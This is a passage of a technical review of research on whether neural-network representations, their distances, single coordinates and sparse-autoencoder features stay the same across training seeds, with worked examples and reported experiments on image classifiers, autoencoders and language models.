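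- The team expected pairs without weight decay to disagree about nearest neighbours, but all 96 agreed at 250,000 images. The tolerance was very loose, however. A pair could pass while sharing only 16 per cent of its neighbours, and the outputs of two such runs shared 19 per cent on average.

The theorem's mechanism was present but weak. Under the gradient-flow approximation, the starting imbalance survived and added to the disagreement, by about a fifth as much as the imbalance that momentum created. Under momentum, the final imbalance did not resemble the initial one. At 250,000 images, 71 per cent of the extra disagreement in u came from a stretch that all the runs shared. A shared stretch can still increase the distance between runs if it magnifies directions in which their outputs already differ.

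Weight decay on M and W also did little to stabilise distances in the 256 features before them. The share of neighbours that two runs had in common differed by at most 0.011 between treatments. Many researchers measure distances in those features, and they would gain little from this weight decay.

Two other studies of image classifiers suggest the same limit. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compared ResNet-20 networks with copies perturbed at various times in training. With weight decay, the distances between their representations, measured by an angle based on CKA, closely matched the results of the main experiment. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations and nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55,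 where 1 is a perfect linear match. Canonical correlations do not depend on the gauge, so this difference must have another source. The two models also assigned quite different class probabilities, another case of equal performance with different predictions. The same study found that wider networks had more similar representations on synthetic data.

### Neighbours and subspaces

A distance matrix determines each input's nearest neighbours, so two runs with the same distances have the same neighbour lists. Neighbour lists can also be repeatable when distances are not. For example, if every distance in one run is the square of the corresponding distance in another, all the neighbour lists are identical, but the CKA can still be below 1.

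Shi and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a gauge will leave an input's list of nearest neighbours unchanged. Let κ be the largest factor by which the ratio of a pair's squared distance in one run to its squared distance in another varies across pairs of inputs. An input keeps its ten nearest neighbours if the squared distance to the eleventh is more than κ times the squared distance to the tenth. These two distances usually differ by only a few per cent, so κ has to be very close to 1. The condition held for at least 94 per cent of test inputs in autoencoders with one of the three remedies, but for at most 5 per cent in the image classifiers.

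The guarantee is conservative, and most neighbours stay the same without it. Giving one classifier the gauge of another changed only 2 to 6 per cent of its neighbours. Differences in what the networks had learned changed far more, and those differences depended on the training objective. The team also trained networks with contrastive losses, which pull together the representations of two distorted copies of the same image. With 500,000 images, two such runs shared 72 per cent of each image's ten nearest neighbours under one loss and 64 per cent under another, compared with 19 per cent for the classifiers' outputs. Much of the difference probably arises because ordinary classification rewards a network for separating the classes but hardly constrains how it arranges images within a class.

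The share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common also depends on the number of test inputs, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are usually much closer in a larger test set. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a test set from 256 to 16,384 inputs, the overlap between image models and language models fell from 9.1 to 0.85 per cent. For pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in seed, the overlap stayed almost the same.

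A gauge also does not change the subspace, which here means the set of all readings that a linear probe, with any choice of weights, could produce on the test inputs. In the autoencoder experiment, subspaces agreed reliably from 4,096 examples under every training method, including plain gradient descent, where no pair agreed on distances. This is the geometric counterpart of the earlier result that a refitted, unpenalised probe gives the same reading under any gauge. The subspaces agree here because an optimal autoencoder keeps only the directions it needs for reconstruction. Networks that carry different unused information can also have different subspaces.

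### Maps that differ from early in pretraining

Distances can also differ between seeds in ways that affect what a model can learn later. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on text stating geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, without their coordinates, so any map inside a model had to come from these relations. The runs differed only in their initial weights and data order.

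All 278 runs used weight decay, and their final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another. Yet when Yang and Park plotted the cities from the models' fifth layer, the maps looked markedly different. The differences appeared early in pretraining and lasted to the end. The evidence is a gallery of pictures, each with its own fitted projection, so the pictures do not show how much of the difference a gauge could explain.

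The models also differed in how well they learned a new task, giving the signed angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Yang and Park fine-tuned each model on examples whose cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on examples that mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Pretraining loss explained only 17 per cent of this variance. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 per cent of the variance.

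A model's score after fine-tuning was largely settled before pretraining ended. The team also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point at which each first reached the same loss, and these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores from the finished models. Neither the initial weights nor the data order was good or bad in itself. When the team recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score did not predict the scores of new runs that reused its initial weights or its data order.

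To test whether the representation was the cause, Yang and Park copied it from one run to another. They added the term

‖h₅(x) − h₅ᵗ(x)‖²

to the loss, where h₅ is the fifth-layer representation of the model in training and h₅ᵗ is that of a successful run, the teacher. Two models that had scored below 10 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning now reached 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to match the teacher's outputs instead left them at 7 per cent, even though their predictions moved closer to the teacher's. However, the gain depended on keeping the extra term during fine-tuning. When the team switched it off after the copying stage, the final scores were only 13 and 10 per cent, so the teacher was still guiding the model while it learned the new task.

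In a separate set of runs, the team gave models the true coordinates of the cities as an extra input to every layer after the first. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17 to 90 per cent. When the team instead shuffled the coordinates between cities, so that each city had a fixed but wrong position throughout training, accuracy stayed at 17 per cent.

Copying a teacher's representation could make distances agree across seeds even where weight decay does not, but it requires choosing a teacher. Simple summaries of the geometry were little help in choosing one, since none had an absolute correlation above 0.16 with the fine-tuning score. A probe for the answer to the new task did better, as the top tenth of models by probe score included 7 of the 15 most successful runs, compared with one or two expected in a random tenth.

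Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on language models from the PolyPythias, using questions that require combining two facts learned separately. At 160 million parameters, copying a strong seed's tenth layer into the weakest seed raised accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent. A control that held the weakest seed close to its own original representation reached 26 per cent. Copying the second layer gave no improvement over the control.

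## Single coordinates of an embedding

Researchers sometimes treat one coordinate of a representation as a measurement. They may look for a "dimension 17" that responds to stripes, or give stored representations (often called embeddings) to a decision tree, which splits on one coordinate at a time. Rotating all the representations together preserves the distances between them but mixes their coordinates, so two training runs can produce the same distances but unrelated values in dimension 17.

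### Three seeds on CIFAR-100

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with three seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They kept the 512 numbers that each network computes just before its final layer. For each coordinate, they correlated its values under two seeds across the test images, then averaged over coordinates and pairs of seeds. This average, the per-dimension reliability, was 0.003, so on average a coordinate in one run was almost useless for predicting the same coordinate in another.

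They then aligned the runs by orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one run's representations closest to another's. Let A and B hold the two runs' representations of the same images, one image per row. The method computes the singular value decomposition AᵀB = USVᵀ and multiplies A by R = UVᵀ. Li and Ni fitted R on a random half of the test images and measured a per-dimension reliability of 0.813 on the other half. Changing the reference seed or fitting on between 25 and 75 per cent of the images changed this figure by less than 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure raised reliability from 0.005 to 0.902.

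Measures that ignore rotations showed similar agreement on CIFAR-100 without any alignment. Distances between pairs of images had a correlation of 0.823 across seeds, and CKA was 0.852.

The figure of 0.813 is not evidence that dimension 17 is a natural unit. An aligned coordinate is a weighted mixture of all 512 coordinates of the other run, with weights chosen to match the reference run. Rotating both runs' aligned representations again by the same matrix would leave their total covariance unchanged, so the new axes would be about as repeatable overall. The alignment shows that the runs share a space, but using the reference run's axes to describe it is a convention.

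The figure of 0.003 does not by itself show that the networks learned different units, because two networks with identical units in a different order would also score near zero. Li and Ni did not test whether reordering alone would restore the agreement. A rotation could also explain the disagreement, because the final layer can undo it. However, the network's last activation function, a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Most rotations would produce negative coordinates, which this architecture cannot output, so training may favour some axes.

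### When to correct or compare a measurement

Li and Ni require researchers to state their unit, replicates and protocols before correcting or comparing measurements. The unit is the thing measured, such as an image. Replicates are interchangeable repetitions to average over, such as seeds. A protocol is a setting reported with the result, such as the number of solved examples in a prompt. For a single coordinate, a seed counts as a replicate only if the coordinate means the same thing under every seed, so researchers have to align the coordinates across seeds before averaging.

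Skipping that step can produce impossible correlations. Noise weakens correlations, and Spearman's standard correction divides an observed correlation r by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose an unaligned dimension 17 has a reliability of 0.003 and a correlation of 0.1 with a perfectly reliable human rating. Dividing 0.1 by √0.003, or about 0.055, gives a "corrected" correlation of 1.8, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

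Averaging over seeds doesn't rescue the unaligned coordinate either. The reliability of an average over K seeds is

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one seed. With ρ = 0.003, it would take about 1,300 seeds to reach 0.8, and the average would mix unrelated features. With the aligned value of 0.813, three seeds are enough for 0.93.

Spearman's correction can fail even when the measurement is well defined. Li and Ni compared two scores for how hard each CIFAR-100 image is to learn. Within each class, they averaged each score over two seeds and applied the correction. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They also proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite under mild conditions, even if the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds.

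Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by upper confidence bounds on them, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 units, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With at most 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, it made no correction in 84 to 94 per cent of runs, so it helps little when the data are poor.

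Comparisons between models should analyse each protocol separately and name a winner only if the evidence favours the same model in all of them. On a set of school science questions, the language model Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, but lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings would put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal.

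### Consistent representations and correct ones

The rule requires coordinates to keep their meaning, but it doesn't specify when training makes them do so. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) split this question into statistical identifiability, which means that runs agree with each other, and structural identifiability, which means that runs recover the factors that generated the data, such as an object's position and colour.

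Both definitions allow a set H of transformations and an error ε. Let f and f′ be the representations from any two runs that minimise the expected loss. They are statistically near-identifiable up to H if some h in H satisfies

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for essentially every input x. If u(x) denotes the true factors, structural near-identifiability requires instead that every such f has some h in H with

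‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The choice of H determines which measurements are repeatable. If H contains every invertible linear map, a refitted linear probe can give the same readings in each run, but distances may differ. If H contains only rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts), distances agree as well. Single coordinates agree only if H contains only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. These changes are harmless, since a coordinate for horizontal position, for example, can increase in either direction.

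Runs that recover the true factors u also agree with each other. If a rigid map brings each of two runs within δ of u, then a rigid map also brings them within 2δ of each other. But runs can agree without recovering the true factors. For example, fitting a straight line to the same curved data by least squares always gives the same line, which misses the curvature.

The definitions assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so they leave out disagreements that arise because networks have learned different functions. Most of the disagreements between Shi and colleagues' image classifiers arose this way.

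### From equal predictions to a linear map

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two classifiers or language models give the same probabilities on every input, and their classes are diverse enough, then their representations at the last hidden layer differ only by an invertible linear map.

The reason is short. Suppose the score for class y is t(y)·h(x), where t(y) is that class's weight vector, and ignore constant offsets. The probabilities determine the differences between scores, so for two runs with equal probabilities,

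(t(y) − t(y₀))·h(x) = (t′(y) − t′(y₀))·h′(x),

where y₀ is any fixed reference class. If h has D coordinates, take D of these equations and stack the weight differences into square matrices T and T′. Then T·h(x) = T′·h′(x), and if both matrices are invertible, h(x) = T⁻¹T′·h′(x).

The matrices can be invertible only if there are more than D classes. Li and Ni's CIFAR-100 networks have 512 coordinates but only 100 classes, which give at most 99 independent differences. Equal predictions would leave the other 413 directions unconstrained, so this theorem doesn't imply the agreement those networks showed after a rotation. Training must have favoured similar solutions in the unconstrained directions, or left little variation there. In language models, the classes are tens of thousands of word pieces, so these models can easily meet the condition.

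Exactly equal probabilities are another matter. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that practical models rarely have them.

### Decoders that barely distort distances

Earlier layers reach the output through further nonlinear layers, so the argument about score differences no longer works. Nelson and colleagues replace it with a limit on how much those later layers distort distances. Call the later part g, the decoder. Its distortion is at most L if, for any two nearby representations z and z′,

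‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

With L = 0, g preserves distances exactly, and with L = 0.1, it stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1.1.

Suppose two runs produce the same outputs, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). Undoing the second decoder gives f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies g and then the inverse of g′. Each of these steps distorts distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so T distorts them by at most (1 + L)². If Δ is the largest distance between any two representations, T changes a distance by at most Δ((1 + L)² − 1), or Δ(2L + L²). An existing theorem in geometry states that a map which nearly preserves distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly, and such a map is rigid. This gives the bound

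ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c depends only on the number of coordinates D.

The bound is far too loose to certify a real network. For three coordinates, c is about 18.8, so a decoder with 1 per cent distortion has a bound of 2.7Δ. This is worse than the 2Δ guaranteed by shifting the two representations so that one input coincides. Reducing the bound to a tenth of Δ would require L to be about 0.000014. The theorem is more useful for showing that runs should approach a rigid relation as the decoder's distortion approaches zero.

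Its assumptions also exclude some familiar cases. The representations must fill a region without gaps or dents, which is doubtful for a classifier that separates its classes into clusters. The decoder must never give two representations the same output, so it cannot ignore information, whereas the heads in Sevetlidis's experiments did. The extension to classifiers and language models relies on their last hidden layer, but models with equal predictions can still differ there by a linear map. If that map stretches the space, earlier layers may differ by a stretch as well. Ruling this out would require a limit on the distortion of the final layer too.

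Nelson and colleagues point to weight decay and spectral normalisation as ways to reduce distortion during training. The effect of weight decay on distances in linear autoencoders fits this account, and spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch its input. Nelson and colleagues concede that the distortion limit is hard to check in practical networks.

### Varying the distortion on handwritten digits

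To test the prediction, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each encoder compressed an image to two numbers, and a decoder with three hidden layers reconstructed it. The weight matrices preserved lengths as far as their shapes allowed, so the decoder's distortion came from its activation function, a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by α. The distortion factor is at most 1/α³, or 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 64 for α = 0.25. With α = 1 the decoder is linear and preserves distances exactly, like the balanced autoencoders of the previous section.

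The team trained ten pairs of runs at each of six values of α and dropped 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction. For each remaining pair, they found the best rigid map between the two runs and measured the average distance that remained. This distance fell towards zero as the decoder's measured distortion fell. Separate autoencoders for each digit gave the same pattern.

The decoders that distorted distances least reconstructed the images less well. The team fitted the curve relating error to distortion with two free constants, so the experiment supports the predicted trend but does not test the size of the bound.

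### From a linear map to a signed permutation

Suppose two runs differ by an invertible linear map M, so that h′ = Mh, and both have mean zero. Whitening replaces h with z = Σ^(−1/2)h, where Σ is its covariance matrix. The second run's covariance is Σ′ = MΣMᵀ, and its whitened representation is

z′ = Σ′^(−1/2)·M·h = Σ′^(−1/2)·M·Σ^(1/2)·z.

We write U for the matrix that multiplies z on the right-hand side. Then UUᵀ = Σ′^(−1/2)·MΣMᵀ·Σ′^(−1/2) = I, so whitening has removed all stretching and skewing, and U is a rotation or reflection.

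Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so variance cannot distinguish one direction from another. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the distribution instead. A mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

Take two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A direction at angle θ to the first gives the reading cos θ·s₁ + sin θ·s₂, whose variance is 1 for every θ. Its excess kurtosis, the average fourth power minus 3, is

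−2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

This quantity is zero for a Gaussian. Here it is −1 at 45 degrees and reaches −2 only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where the reading is s₁, s₂, −s₁ or −s₂. A second run, rotated by any amount, contains the same four directions. If each run's axes lie along these directions, the two runs can differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates.

Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs nearly match up to a linear map, they nearly match up to a signed permutation after whitening and ICA. If the error in the first match is ε, the error in the second is at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ grow if some direction has very little variance, or if the best axes are only slightly better than nearby ones.

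Whitening, ICA and Procrustes alignment all work on the activations of a finished network. Of the steps so far, only limiting the decoder's distortion changes training. Procrustes needs both runs' activations on the same inputs to find the rotation. ICA finds each run's axes separately and needs shared inputs only to match the coordinates and their signs across runs.

### Pairs of pretrained networks

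Nelson and colleagues then compared pairs of existing networks. For each pair they found the best signed permutation, the best rigid map (allowing an overall change of scale) and the best linear map, and also tried ICA. The table gives the average distance between the matched representations of an input, divided by the largest distance between any two representations. The last column gives the share of the gap between the permutation and rigid-map distances that ICA closed.

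| Pair | Permutation | ICA | Best rigid map | Best linear map | Gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden patches of images. One of the autoencoder comparisons is between models of different sizes, so not every difference in the table comes from the seed.

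For ResNet-18, the best reordering left nearly twice the error of the best rigid map. This partly answers the question Li and Ni left open, since it suggests that such networks do not simply contain the same units in a different order. ICA reduced the error in every pair, but closed more than half of the gap in only one. For Pythia, it reduced the error by just 0.017, so a researcher could not rely on its coordinates keeping their meaning between runs.

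The results match the theory less closely than the paper suggests. The theory predicts a rigid relation for the masked autoencoders, but allowing any linear map cut the error to between a third and a half of its value under a rigid map. For Pythia, where the theory predicts only a linear relation, allowing any linear map made little difference. Some of the reduction in error may be due to overfitting, because the team fitted and tested each map on the same representations.

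The size of the errors is also hard to interpret. A few extreme inputs would increase the largest distance and make every error in a row look smaller. The table has no baseline either, such as the error from assigning every input the average representation.

### Whether the coordinates match real factors

Agreement on coordinates is more valuable when the coordinates correspond to something in the world. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, they approximately do. The data must come from independent, non-Gaussian factors through a process that barely distorts distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

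They tested this on image collections with known factors, using modularity, a score for how far each coordinate depends on only one factor. On Shapes3D, a collection of simple generated scenes, ICA raised the modularity of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.36 to 0.78. On MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robot arm, modularity rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, with a standard error of 0.12. They also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which a researcher with unlabelled data could not do. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that several standard scores of this kind measure recovery properly only under particular assumptions about the data and the encoder.

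A test on microscope images of cells suggests that ICA's axes can be useful even when the true factors are unknown. Decision trees used the representations of a large masked autoencoder to detect whether a gene had been disabled. For all six genes, ICA raised AUC by 0.004 to 0.025 over whitening alone, and by 0.023 to 0.043 over a random rotation of the whitened representations. The experiment used only one trained network, so it doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same axes.

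### When ICA fails

ICA cannot find axes if the factors are Gaussian. Rotating independent Gaussian variables with equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, and every direction has an excess kurtosis of zero. ICA can still recover the axes if only one factor is Gaussian, but with two or more it cannot determine the axes within the space they span. Nearly Gaussian factors are also a problem. In the two-factor example, replacing the common excess kurtosis of −2 with κ gives κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which equals κ(3 + cos 4θ)/4. The sharpness of its peak is proportional to κ. If κ is −0.02, the peak is a hundred times flatter than at −2, and small differences between runs can rotate the axes by a large angle.

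Whitening the representations during training removes differences of scale and skew but leaves them free to rotate, so single coordinates can still change with the seed. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) analyses an objective of this kind for data with several views of the same thing, such as images from different cameras. It trains an encoder for each view so that the whitened representations correlate as strongly as possible. When the factors are Gaussian, the paper's theorem guarantees recovery of the subspace that the views share, but not of single axes within it.

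ICA can fail in another way when the underlying factors are dependent. If large objects in a data set also tend to be bright, there may be no rotation that makes all the coordinates independent. ICA will still return the axes that score best, but they need not correspond to size and brightness. Different runs may find the same axes if those score clearly better than the alternatives. If several sets of axes score almost equally well, two runs may return different ones.

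Linear ICA also returns at most as many components as the representation has coordinates. If a network represents more features than that, using overlapping directions, no set of axes can separate them all.

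## Sparse-autoencoder features: which ones return under a new seed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary with more directions than the layer has coordinates, such as 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, whereas ICA is limited to one component per coordinate. The SAE expresses each representation as a combination of a few of these directions. A feature is one direction together with its activation, which is how much of that direction a given representation contains. Researchers interpret the activation as a sign that a concept, such as a percentage or an adverb of frequency, is present.

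Researchers often train a single sparse autoencoder and interpret its features. If a sparse autoencoder trained with another seed lacks one of those features, that feature may reflect the seed more than the language model.

### Training a dictionary on a frozen model

An encoder matrix E computes the activations z from a representation h, and a decoder matrix W rebuilds the representation from them:

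z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Wz + c.

The ReLU keeps activations from being negative, b and c are constant offsets, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σⱼ zⱼ,

averaged over millions or billions of tokens (word pieces). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most activations to zero, and α sets its strength. TopK dictionaries, which most of the experiments below use, have no such penalty. They keep only the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The columns of W normally have length 1. Without that rule, training could double a column and halve its activation, which lowers the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

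In all these experiments, researchers retrain only the dictionary and keep the language model frozen, much like refitting a probe on the same network. Comparing dictionaries is simpler than comparing probes on separately trained networks, because both dictionaries describe the same vectors in the same coordinates. Researchers can therefore compare their directions by cosine without an alignment map. Retraining the language model as well would add the variation described in the earlier sections.

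### Matching features between runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers need a rule for matching features across seeds, and the share that return depends on that rule.

In nearest matching, each feature in dictionary A is paired with the feature in B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so two features in A can have the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each feature in B at most once, usually choosing the pairs that maximise the total cosine similarity. In both cases, a pair counts as a match only if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, commonly 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees).

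Suppose each dictionary has four features, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| Feature in A | Nearest in B | Cosine | One-to-one partner | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | 0.95 | B1 | 0.95 |
| A2 | B2 | 0.80 | B2 | 0.80 |
| A3 | B2 | 0.75 | B3 | 0.40 |
| A4 | B4 | 0.65 | B4 | 0.65 |

At a threshold of 0.7, nearest matching from A's side gives 75 per cent, because B2 is the match for both A2 and A3. One-to-one matching gives 50 per cent. Nearest matching from B's side also gives 50 per cent, because no feature in A is close enough to B3 or B4. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises nearest matching from A's side to 100 per cent and one-to-one matching to 75 per cent. A stricter rule also requires a cosine of 0.7 between the encoder directions. If A2 and B2 fail that test, only A1 still has a match, and the share is 25 per cent.

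### Shared features and orphans

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strict rule. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, one to one, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

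The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The cosines fell into two groups, one from features with a close counterpart and one from "orphans" paired with a largely unrelated feature. Matching each feature to its nearest counterpart gave almost the same shares, so features with the same nearest counterpart, like A2 and A3 in the example, were not the reason the figures were low.

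The number of orphans fell only slowly as the number of dictionaries for Pythia-160M grew from two to nine. With nine, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight, and the remaining 65 per cent returned at least once. If a typical pair of dictionaries shares 42 per cent of their features, at most 42 per cent can return every time, so at least 23 per cent must return under some seeds but not others.

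Many orphans looked like reasonable features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test of how well it predicted the feature's activations. The feature's partner in the second run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Features that returned in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a good description did not guarantee that a feature would return.

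Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Agreement between those dictionaries may therefore come partly from their shared initial weights.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each feature returns by training 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. All the dictionaries used k = 64 and the same data in the same order. A feature's reappearance rate is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They used nearest matching, and one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features.

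The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries would share about 75 per cent of their features on average. About 52 per cent of features were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05. (Another table in the paper gives 45 and 8 per cent for what seems to be the same setting.) The remaining 38 per cent must have had an average rate of about 0.6 to produce the overall mean.

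With more training, the unstable group's share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens, ten times the amount in the main experiment.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

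To test how much the features matter, the team set the activations of either N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones to zero and measured how well the remaining features rebuilt the representation. They removed more unstable features because those are less active. At the average frequencies above, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group, which somewhat biases the test towards a larger effect for that group. Even so, removing the unstable features barely reduced the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2's next-token prediction when the team put the rebuilt representations back into the model.

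In another control, dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable features, but automatically generated descriptions of their features could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether a new dictionary covers the same region of the space even when individual features do not return. They first measured the effective rank of each group's directions, which was 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions for the unstable features, depending on the cut-off, and about 80 per cent for an equal number of stable features.

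Next they took the r strongest directions among one run's unstable features and measured how much of another run's unstable features lay in the subspace those directions span. The measure is ‖PX‖²/‖X‖², where P projects onto the subspace and the columns of X are the other run's unstable directions. The resulting fraction was close to the one obtained with the other run's own r strongest directions. This comparison is needed because the subspace is large, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction.

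A third test used a classifier to predict, from a feature's direction alone, whether the feature is unstable. A classifier fitted on one run worked almost as well on another, so a feature's direction helps predict whether it will return under a new seed.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

A plane is enough to show how a subspace can return when none of its features do. Suppose one run learns three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

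a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

A second run learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees:

b₁ = (½, √3/2), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (½, −√3/2).

Each feature in one dictionary has a cosine of 0.5 with its two nearest features in the other, so none of them matches at a threshold of 0.7. But either dictionary can build any point in the plane from at most two features with positive activations. The first dictionary represents the point (1, 0) as a₁ alone. The second represents it as b₁ + b₃, because (½, √3/2) + (½, −√3/2) = (1, 0). Conversely, b₁ = a₁ + a₂.

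If the representations are spread evenly over all directions in the plane, the two dictionaries have the same training loss. Rotating the first dictionary's encoder and decoder by 60 degrees gives the second, and the same rotation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the reconstruction error and the sparsity are equal. The dictionary that training produces then depends on the seed.

The ambiguity disappears if the data have preferred directions. Suppose every representation is a positive multiple of a₁, a₂ or a₃. The first dictionary then represents each input with one feature, while the second uses two, with twice the total activation and therefore a higher sparsity penalty. A successful run would find the first dictionary under any seed.

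Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on these data recovered the generic directions almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2, where the subspace has several hundred dimensions.

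The plane also shows a weakness in the matching rule. With four features 90 degrees apart, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, all four features would therefore count as returning, however the second dictionary was rotated.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for such false matches. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k, and measured a feature's crowding as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded features returned more often. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate. At k = 64, a random stable feature was more crowded than a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time. Activation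 frequency was a much weaker predictor, at 61 per cent.

False matches do not seem to explain this. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The result is also consistent with the account based on planes, because three features in a plane are least crowded when they are 120 degrees apart.

Correlating activations also tests measurement stability more directly than comparing directions does, because it compares the readings themselves. Two features can have similar directions and still respond to different inputs, as the next set of experiments shows.

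### Larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared dictionaries of three sizes. They used Gemini Embedding 2, which turns a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. At each size, they trained two dictionaries with different seeds and matched their features one to one at a decoder cosine of 0.7.

| Features in dictionary | k | Matched | Share matched (%) | Average share of texts that activate a feature |
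|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8 | 1 in 16 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0 | 1 in 128 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5 | 1 in 512 |

As the dictionaries grew, the number of features matched across seeds rose 38-fold, but the number of unmatched features rose faster, so the matched share fell.

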